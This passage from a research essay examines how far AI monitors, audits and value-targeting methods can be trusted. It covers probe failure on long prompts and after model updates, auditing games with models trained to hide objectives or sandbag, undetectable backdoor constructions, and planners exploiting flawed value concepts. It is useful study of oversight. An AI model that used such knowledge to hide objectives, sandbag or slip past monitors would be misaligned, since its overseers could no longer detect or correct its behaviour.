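The linear probe has an average error of 6.2 per cent but fails almost completely on long prompts. It averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 900 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only a thousandth of the result. The selected probe instead looks for the highest-scoring short stretch of text. This can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain a high-scoring stretch. One probe that used the highest scores missed none of the harmful long prompts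 but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless ones.

Both probes in the table were trained only on shorter prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. In another version, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of cases to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Moving a probe to another model

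A probe can stop working if its model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four concepts on two language models, then applied them after the models were updated. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, did so in 43 to 54 per cent. The information was usually still there but in a different direction, and realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

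Small changes in AUROC can be misleading. Across all updates, the AUROC of Duan's probe for high-stakes prompts fell by a median of 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Moving a probe between independently trained models is harder, because their activations don't correspond number by number. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between pairs of models using ordinary text without concept labels. Probes carried through these maps kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's margin over chance in AUROC.

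Suppose that a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, and that a probe transferred from another model keeps 85 per cent of the margin above chance, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47, or 0.90. If the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms falls from 63 to 30 per cent. A transferred probe can therefore keep most of the AUROC but lose about half of the detections at a low false-alarm rate.

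Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transfer probes between models without fitting a map. They describe each text by how closely its activations resemble those of several hundred reference texts. Every model receives the same reference texts, so a probe trained on these similarities in one model can run on another. The researchers used other models to choose which probe to transfer. Within each of their main groups of tasks, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85 per cent of the AUROC above chance.

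Some probes again failed despite a good average. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem correctly had an AUROC of only 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The model contained the information, but not in the form that the transferred probe was trained to detect. Probes for factual questions transferred well to the same model, so success with one concept is weak evidence of success with another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) similarly found that most probes transferred reasonably well between two small language models, but those for programming code and for language did not until the researchers retrained them.

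Interventions require more agreement than probes. Besides raising an alarm, an owner might want to correct the model by pushing its activations in some direction. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred such directions between models, the directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept less than the corresponding probes did. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the simple difference between the averages did. Errors in the maps may explain part of the loss between models, but a monitor that transfers successfully gives little assurance that an intervention will too.

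An owner who wants to reuse a probe should therefore test it on labelled examples from the new model, at the threshold they intend to use. Reusing the probe avoids most of the labelling needed to train a new one, but the owner still needs labelled examples to check that it works.

### When five misses are tolerable

If each wrongly promised refund costs the supermarket £50, the five misses cost £250. Reading 10,094 flagged transcripts at a minute each takes about 168 hours, which costs about £2,500 at £15 an hour. The monitor is worthwhile if the supermarket can cancel the 95 refunds it finds, since that saves £4,750. But most of the cost comes from false alarms, so the supermarket might do better with a higher threshold, even though it would miss more refunds.

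An average detection rate is enough here because the misses are independent, the shop can recover from each one, and its accountants will notice some of them later. An audit examines a model for a limited time, but a monitor keeps running on real inputs, so each discovered miss can become a new training example.

The calculation changes if a bad transcript is one in which the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the monitor is almost certain to miss at least one of 100 such answers. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000. To show by testing that the miss rate is this low, the shop would need the monitor to catch every one of about 30,000 labelled examples of dangerous answers.

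A second check can reduce misses only if it covers transcripts that the first one passed. A person who reads only the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but never sees the five misses. Someone who reads 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts has about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of them. If a second monitor checks every transcript and catches 80 per cent of what the first one misses, one bad transcript remains on average. If both monitors rely on the same misleading cue, all five may remain. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model often worked better than either alone, which suggests that the two make somewhat different mistakes.

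The shop also has to know that five is the right number. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 bad transcripts in a test, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent, and that range applies only to transcripts like those in the test. If customers began pasting in very long documents, a monitor like the linear probe for Gemini could go from missing 14 per cent of bad cases to missing nearly all of them, even if nobody was trying to evade it.

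Average-case agreement is not enough where users, training or the system itself select for cases that the monitor misses. The bounds on selection then allow a much higher failure rate than the one measured in testing. The monitor is still worth keeping as one of several defences, because it may catch careless misuse and ordinary mistakes. But the owner also has to limit the damage from cases it misses. The supermarket could require staff to approve every large refund, and could show customers the manufacturer's allergy label instead of the assistant's answer.

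## Judging agreement for auditing a trained model

An audit is a time-limited examination of a trained model, meant to support a claim about what the model will do. Unlike the operator of a monitor, an auditor has to make claims about inputs nobody has sent yet. How closely the auditor's concepts have to match the model's depends on the claim.

### What the auditor signs

Suppose that a supermarket buys its chat assistant from another company and hires an auditor before any customer uses it. The supermarket might want any of these statements:

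- *Usual behaviour.* The assistant gives correct advice about refunds in at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary conversations.
- *No objective of a certain kind.* The assistant isn't trying to steer customers towards brands that its maker owns.
- *No trigger.* No message makes the assistant reveal another customer's address.

Average-case agreement can support the claim about usual behaviour. By the rule of 3/N, 3,000 random conversations without an error are enough to support an error rate below about 0.1 per cent. If the auditor uses a second language model to judge the advice, the judge's concept of correct advice only has to match the shop's on conversations like these. Any disagreement between them adds to the bound, so if the judge and the shop's staff disagree on 0.5 per cent of conversations, the test supports only an error rate below about 0.6 per cent.

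Average-case agreement helps more with finding an objective than with ruling one out. A rough match between concepts is enough to provide a lead, because an auditor who suspects steering can test for it by swapping the brand names and checking whether the advice still favours the maker. If the auditor finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the method has found such objectives in similar models.

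The claim about triggers is a worst-case claim about every possible message, so average-case agreement can't establish it.

### One input in a million

If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.999999^3,000) of finding the misbehaviour. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3 million tests. If the model handles a million conversations a week, it will misbehave about once a week.

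*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) warns that a sample with no events looks the same whether the events are absent or rare. In its experiment, tools were set to fail at random at several rates. At the three lowest rates, no tool failed in any of the 90 groups of trials, because the groups were too small. The empty results looked like the collapse in model behaviour that the original hypothesis predicted.

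Researchers are developing ways to estimate such probabilities without millions of tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often small language models would produce a particular token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It scores activations by how close they come to producing the token, keeps the highest-scoring ones, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

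The method samples from a simplified model of the network's activations, so its estimates are biased where that model is wrong. A rival method tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider preferable when missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm. They tested only networks with one, two and four layers. The auditor must also name the event in advance and specify an input distribution, so the result is still an average-case estimate.

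### Which model the evidence describes

The assistant being audited may not be a random draw from the models examined before it. If it isn't, finding no hidden loyalties in hundreds of ordinary assistants is weaker evidence that this one has none.

If the maker trained 20 assistants and kept the one with the best sales figures, that assistant could be up to 20 times as likely to steer customers as a typical one under the density-ratio bound. If someone fine-tuned the assistant to steer customers, how rarely ordinary assistants do so is irrelevant.

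A company can also change how its model responds to an audit. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the company's models can fit any data, no method of choosing audit questions estimates properties such as demographic parity better than random sampling does. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Well-chosen questions help only when a model's answers to them constrain its answers to other questions, and large networks are flexible enough that this constraint is weak.

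### Audits with a known answer

Researchers measure how well audits work by running auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can uncover an objective a model has learned to hide. It doesn't establish a general success rate, because even if the teams were a random sample, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

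Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It finished with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

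The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another language model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompt-based tools.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a tool only on the easiest group would therefore have far too much confidence in a clean result from the hardest.

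These rates may not apply to a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves traces that may make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Some audits may fail because the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against an unaltered Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed. This problem may affect the main AuditBench results less, because they come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviours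 more strongly than the original Llama model.

Audits also seem to work best when a model's written reasoning reveals what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent searched for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. Without access to the models' activations, it succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). Models that leave the bias out of their written reasoning are harder to audit and more worrying.

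Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game in which the builders tried to mislead the auditors. The builders prepared two models that underperformed on some tests and three harmless models with odd habits that could cause false alarms. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one underperforming model, missed the other, and flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

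Training a model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some harmless models, so it didn't reliably distinguish between the two kinds. A developer could still use this training to remove underperformance without knowing which models had it. The game involved only one team of auditors, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't provide a statistical guarantee.

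### Two dictionaries for one model

An auditor with access to a model's activations can also look for its concepts directly. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions called features and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + …,

where each e is a feature and almost all the z's are zero for any given h. The auditor reads descriptions of the features, which a language model usually writes, and looks for something like "recommends the maker's own brand". In AuditBench, a dictionary helped the agent discover one group's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without it, although dictionaries brought little benefit overall.

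A dictionary may not list every concept in the model, so the absence of a suspicious feature is weaker evidence than it would be if the list were complete. The dictionary is itself a learner, and two dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and paired up their features. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the autoencoder's encoder, which reads activations, and its decoder, which reconstructs them. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent.

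Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One dictionary had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. An auditor with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model didn't represent the first concept.

Training more dictionaries helps less than one might expect. If every feature in one dictionary had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of eight others, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent were missing from all eight, so some features must appear in almost every dictionary and others in hardly any. An auditor would need 59 dictionaries to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a feature that appears in 5 per cent of them.

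Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between dictionaries trained with an older method than between those trained with the method they mainly tested, and less overlap between larger dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent, mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so the dictionaries seem to divide up the same information in different ways.

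The features that matter most for ordinary text tend to be stable, which is reassuring for an audit of usual behaviour. It is less reassuring for an audit that looks for a trigger, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance as an average over ordinary text, so a feature that mattered only on one input in a million would look unimportant. They also found that pooling features from several dictionaries produces a more stable dictionary, but it may still lack the feature an auditor needs.

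An auditor who relies on one dictionary should therefore treat a suspicious feature as a lead and test it by changing the inputs. If no suspicious feature turns up, the auditor can report only that this dictionary did not contain one.

### When no efficient test can find a change

Better tools can't remove every limit on auditing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a hidden change that makes it behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger. An auditor who can only query the model and lacks the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that the trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect,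 even with the full weights and training data.

The original classifier and the altered one would pass every practical test of average-case agreement, yet whoever holds the backdoor's key can make them disagree at will. The theorem about auditors with full access doesn't cover large language models, and neither theorem is evidence that ordinary training creates such backdoors. But an auditor who doesn't trust the trainer can't rule out a backdoor just because an audit finds none.

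Because of this result, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
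4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can run the function on m random inputs, learn a new function from the answers, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspect input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the check more reliable. The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers, so m is about 1/(5ε). To be large enough to learn from, it also has to be much larger than the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender then wins with probability at least about 1 − 3d/m.

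If d is 1,000 and the change affects one input in a million, m is 200,000 and the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of the time. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for large networks, the same guarantee would require the change to affect at most one input in a trillion.

This calculation also leaves out computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient detection is possible for any class that is efficiently learnable. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many branches the input passes through. For general circuits of polynomial size, efficient detection is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce the construction used in the impossibility proof, but they think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

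The positive results help with monitoring more than with auditing, because they assume the defender sees the suspect input. They also assume the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of training, and they acknowledge that such a model's trigger would not be chosen at random.

Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) showed that one common kind of backdoor can't have this cryptographic protection. If the attacker's rule for what triggers the backdoor enters training only through the labels of the examples, the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn it too. The auditor needs inputs that did and did not set off the backdoor, so the result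 is more useful for investigating a known incident than for finding the first incident.

### Better access, proofs and narrower claims

An auditor who can't settle a claim by testing the finished model can ask for more access. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training data and a record of the training process might reveal a trigger hidden in the final weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers it could not choose. This would address tampering with the training run but is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer to design the procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and calls for deep and secure access to information.

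For very small models, an auditor can replace sampling with proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 16.8 million possible sequences are few enough to check them all. They also worked out how the networks found the largest number and used this to write shorter proofs.

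| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use a more detailed explanation of those parts | 2 million | 70.2% |

Even these proofs are about average accuracy. The 95.31 per cent bound allows about 787,000 wrong sequences, although the exhaustive check found only about 13,000 per network on average. To rule out a trigger, an auditor would need a proof that covered every sequence. Gross and colleagues also found that small unexplained parts of a network are a serious obstacle to scaling up, because a proof must assume that the errors from these parts combine in the worst possible way.

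The auditor can also suggest a narrower claim, that the assistant has no access to other customers' addresses. "No message makes the assistant reveal another customer's address" covers every possible message and everything the model might have learned. If the supermarket keeps customers' addresses out of the training data and gives the assistant access only to the account of the customer it is talking to, the auditor can check the data and the access controls instead. The assistant might still invent an address, but the only real customer address available to it would be that of the person asking.

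## Judging agreement for pointing a system at human values

Value targeting means making a system pursue a goal specified through a concept in its own model of the world. Developers would look inside a trained system for the concept that corresponds to what people care about, then make the system choose the plans that score highest on it. A faulty concept in a monitor or an audit leads to missed cases, but in value targeting it makes the system choose its actions by a faulty standard.

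*Convergence of abstractions* suggests that once a system's world model represents human values accurately enough, a fairly simple optimiser could use that representation as its target. Developers then wouldn't have to write down human values themselves. The paper describes this approach as far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence, though possibly a key stage of one. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth similarly proposes to learn enough about agency and abstraction to interpret a system's concepts reliably, choose a good target from among them, and "Retarget the Search", which means making the system's existing planning ability serve that target.

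### The pointers problem

Suppose a supermarket wants an AI system to run its fruit section so that customers are satisfied. The system's model needs to contain something that corresponds to what the manager means by a satisfied customer. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth explains that this is difficult because people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another learner's model, correspond to those variables, and what it means for them to correspond.

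Some human concepts correspond to nothing in the world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, a system has nothing to act on. "Tree" is a better case, because examining one tree reveals something about others, and even a learner with a very different model of the world could notice that.

Where a counterpart exists, it can be hard to identify, because people care about the actual state of the world but can report only their estimates of it. Wentworth imagines a system that has someone rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks worlds low if mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The system may infer that people want massacres kept out of the news.

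If people are asked to rank actions instead, they can't predict all the consequences, and an action may not fit their concepts at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted the concepts of premodern people. Observing behaviour isn't enough either, because people's choices don't show how much they care about strangers whom those choices never affect.

A supermarket has a small version of the problem if satisfied customers press a green button on the way out. On ordinary days, "satisfied customer" and "customer who presses the green button" cover nearly the same people, so a system trained on the button presses could learn to pursue either satisfaction or presses. More data from ordinary days would do little to show which goal it had learned. But the two goals lead to different plans, since paying people £1 to press the button serves only the goal of getting more presses.

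If the designers give the system the manager's model of the world, it will also have the manager's mistakes, but a more accurate model may contain no variable for what the manager cares about.

### What natural latents could contribute

Wentworth expects natural latents to help because they let a researcher draw conclusions about the inside of one learner's model from conditions on another's. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a long series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. With the natural latents theorem, a researcher can work out which of the network's activations approximately encode the die's bias.

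In pointing an AI system at human values, Alice would be a person and Bob an AI system whose predictions match hers for the relevant observations. The theorem's counterexamples show that nearly matching predictions may not be enough for their abstractions to agree.

The existing conditions also don't provide the structures, built from several natural latents, that everyday concepts such as cars seem to require. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as a low-level tool for building such structures. The system's goals also have to use the concept itself, which the conditions don't ensure. A system could keep an accurate record of what people mean by "satisfied" to predict what they will say, while pursuing something else.

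### Two claims about values

The things people value, such as friends, trees and freedom from pain, could be natural abstractions even if "human values" is not one. "Human values" would be the whole function that determines how much each thing matters and how to trade one against another. If only the things themselves are natural abstractions, developers might be able to point a system at pain or at apples but would still have to specify the trade-offs.

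Wentworth is much more confident of the first claim than he is that human values are a natural abstraction in their own right. He once put the probability that both the first claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis are true at about 70 per cent, and later raised it to at least 85 per cent.

Even if a system contains a representation of human values, pointing to it is the hard part. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that any model that predicts the world well enough must contain human values somewhere, because it has to predict people. He put the chance that continued progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI without any special method at about 10 per cent. If a system did contain a simple representation of human values, he still gave this path only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. These figures are his own judgements, and no experiment has measured them.

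A system may also contain many concepts close to the intended one, such as what people say they want, what they work towards and what they would approve of. *Reply To* answers the objection that there are too many natural abstractions by arguing that some are more natural than others, depending on how strongly efficient learning algorithms favour them. Ranking concepts this way would narrow the list, but the most natural one might not be the one people want a system to pursue.

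### A planner chooses its own inputs

A sample of ordinary plans can show how often the system's concept and a person's disagree about them. But once the concept becomes a goal, the system searches for plans that score highly, and a plan may score highly because the concept is wrong about it. Picking the highest-scoring of n random plans can multiply the failure rate by n. A planner that improves its plans step by step can raise the rate even further, as searches for adversarial images show.

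*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for robots that plan with a learned world model. The optimiser keeps choosing action sequences whose cost the model underestimates, so the predicted cost can fall while the plan moves away from the training data. The paper doesn't claim that every optimised plan does this.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for matching observed futures, whereas planning requires correct comparisons between plans that nobody has tried. A system that overrates every plan by the same amount still picks the best one, but if it is right about every plan except one terrible plan that it rates as excellent, it picks the terrible plan.

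### How much a planner can lose

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, proved a bound on the resulting loss. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) the cost that the system predicts. The planner picks û, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while u* is the plan with the lowest true cost. If g is the largest difference between predicted and true cost over all the plans considered, then

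D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2g.

The proof has three steps.

1. The true cost of û is at most its predicted cost plus g.
2. The predicted cost of û is at most the predicted cost of u*, because the planner preferred û.
3. The predicted cost of u* is at most its true cost plus g.

The paper's abstract describes the bound as twice the error at the plan the planner chooses, but the theorem requires the largest error over all the candidates. Suppose two plans have true costs of 0 and 5, and the system predicts costs of 6 and 5. It picks the second plan, whose cost it predicted correctly, and loses 5 because it overestimated the cost of the first.

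Error averaged over the training data can't replace g, because the density-ratio bound doesn't cover situations that never occur in the data. If a plan leads to such a situation, the loss could be arbitrarily large even if the average error is zero. The direction of an error also matters, because overrating a bad plan can lead the planner to choose it, while underrating it does no harm.

You et al. also tested whether average error predicts success. They trained world models for two simulated tasks, moving between rooms and pushing an object, using two training methods and three random seeds for each. On the pushing task, the three models trained by the simpler method had prediction errors between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024. When they instead measured how well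 predictions matched reality for plans within the planner's reach, the correlation with success was 0.62.

Three seeds per method are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and one weak model accounts for part of the spread. Choosing models by the second measure also did no better than choosing them by their success rate. You et al. therefore present their results as evidence that average error doesn't always predict success, and don't offer the new measure as a safety test.

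The three-step proof doesn't depend on anything specific to world models, so it holds for any two ways of scoring the same plans. D(u) could be how bad people would consider a plan if they fully understood it, and D̂(u) how bad the plan is according to the system's value concept. The theorem then guarantees a good choice if the two scores are close for every plan the system considers. This is a worst-case requirement, and the system's own search determines which plans it covers. Close scores are sufficient but not necessary, since an equal error on every plan wouldn't change how the plans rank.

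### When the goal is the faulty part

In the experiments by You and colleagues, both costs measure distance to a goal in the system's own representation, so the theorem assumes that this distance is the right thing to minimise. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates two sources of loss. It runs 128 candidate plans in a simulator and compares three of them: the plan the system picks, the plan it would pick if it knew every outcome, and the plan that actually does best. The gap between the first two comes from the world model, while the gap between the last two comes from the goal. Better prediction can't remove the second gap.

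*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studies a reproduction of an existing world model on the task of moving between rooms. When the model predicted 75 steps ahead, its error was only 0.189 times the error of assuming that nothing would change, and the planner never used predictions more than 25 steps ahead. But the planner's measure of distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could count as progress. Among Singh's four versions, those with a better distance measure succeeded more often on long routes, although they were worse at predicting the next step.

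Singh worked on one simple task, and the distance between rooms is far easier to define than human welfare. Even so, we should expect the same failure when pointing a system at human values. Its concept of satisfied customers could rank ordinary plans well but rank extreme plans backwards.

An evaluator can apply the same procedure to values by collecting the plans that the system's search produces, especially the highest-scoring ones, and asking people to judge them. This is a much more relevant test than judging a random sample of plans. But it covers only the plans found so far, and the judges can miss the same things as the person ranking pictures of possible worlds.

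### Convergence that depends on circumstances

The May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains why people and AI systems might share moral concepts now and stop sharing them later. It compares shared concepts to convergent evolution, in which sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs developed similar shapes because they needed to move quickly through water. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look very different. Learners might likewise form the same concepts under similar pressures, then diverge when their design, their training or the strength of optimisation changes.

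Some people take the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, as a sign that training can find a natural abstraction of goodness. If they are right, training a capable learner on human data might be enough for part of alignment, and handing more control to AI systems would be less dangerous. The essay's author fears that the model's concept and the human one might instead agree in very many respects but diverge once strong optimisation depends on them. That would make further reinforcement learning, which trains a model to score highly, more worrying.

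The essay leaves open which of these is true. The case for the pessimistic possibility rests mainly on an analogy with adversarial images, and the essay doesn't report a similar experiment on moral concepts.

One commenter questioned whether the new hypothesis differs much from the old one, because the pressures to predict well and use few resources apply to nearly every learner. They still guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction. Another commenter suggested that human moral instincts evolved in social primates, so "good" might converge across human cultures but not in intelligent insects that live in colonies.

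One reply was that moral instincts differ from moral concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, but they understand both ideas. This favours value targeting, since a system could learn the human concept of goodness without having human motives, and its developers would supply the motive. The worry about optimisation remains, because a learned concept can be accurate enough for understanding people but inaccurate for plans that no person has considered.

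Another commenter proposed training one learner on labels produced by another and checking whether the two generalise in the same way. If the test cases were chosen at random, this would be another average-case measurement. The test would be more informative about pointing a system at human values if the cases came from a search for plans that one of the learners rates highly.

### Yudkowsky's and Soares's doubts

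Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that AI systems would share the relevant human concepts at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, from 2024, Wentworth suggests this is the main difference between them. Wentworth thinks nearly every technical approach to alignment would fail if human concepts had no faithful translation into a system's own terms. Even an instruction to do what people mean would have nothing in the system to refer to. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent.

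In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the learner's own workings. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying. He considers human values heavily reflective. One participant in the discussion pointed out that many human values concern people's own emotional states and control over their own futures.

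Another participant replied that predicting people also requires a model of their inner workings, so an efficient predictor should represent human values fairly explicitly. Representing the values wouldn't make the system share them, but it would give developers a representation to look for. A sceptic objected that what people say they value often differs from what they pursue, and that neither extends coherently to circumstances very unlike today's. If so, people may have no settled view on some of the plans a powerful system would consider, and worst-case agreement about those plans would be meaningless.

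About a year and a half later, Wentworth answered Yudkowsky in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He wrote that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any learner that models people, though he wasn't confident of this. He didn't expect an AI system to use the concept in its own thinking the way a person does. If he is right, developers would have to find human values within the system's model of people, and could not assume that the system uses them in its own planning.

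Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point a system in any intended direction, even when a suitable concept exists. He guessed that this doubt accounted for more of the disagreement. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve that reliably either, so he puts his hopes in methods such as retargeting the search.

Nate Soares, who had independently developed a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), liked the aim but not the mathematics. He agreed that even a superintelligence would need a concept like energy to predict a gas over long periods. But he found that one of Wentworth's earlier theorems applied only to infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows. He also couldn't see how the mathematics led from energy to everyday concepts such as windows.

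The 2025 theorem on natural latents largely answers the first complaint, because it covers as few as two observations and states how errors affect the conclusion. The second complaint still stands, because the structures that would represent everyday concepts are unfinished. Soares also warned, in earlier work on value learning, that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, and neither theorem addresses that problem.

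### Avoiding unfamiliar plans

If worst-case agreement about values is out of reach, developers can restrict how the system uses its concept. One option, which You and colleagues suggest, is to add a penalty p(u) to the predicted cost of unfamiliar plans. Suppose that the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which the system underestimates a plan's cost. By the same steps as before,

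D(û) − D(u*) ≤ D̂(u*) + p(u*) − D(u*).

Only the errors and the penalty for the best plan remain on the right-hand side. If that plan is familiar and the system scores it accurately, little can go wrong. However, the penalty may make the system reject excellent but unfamiliar plans. Developers would also have to show that the penalty is large enough for every dangerous plan, which is still a worst-case claim. The experiments by You and colleagues tested other changes to training, so they don't show how well such a penalty works.

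### Sampling from a trusted distribution

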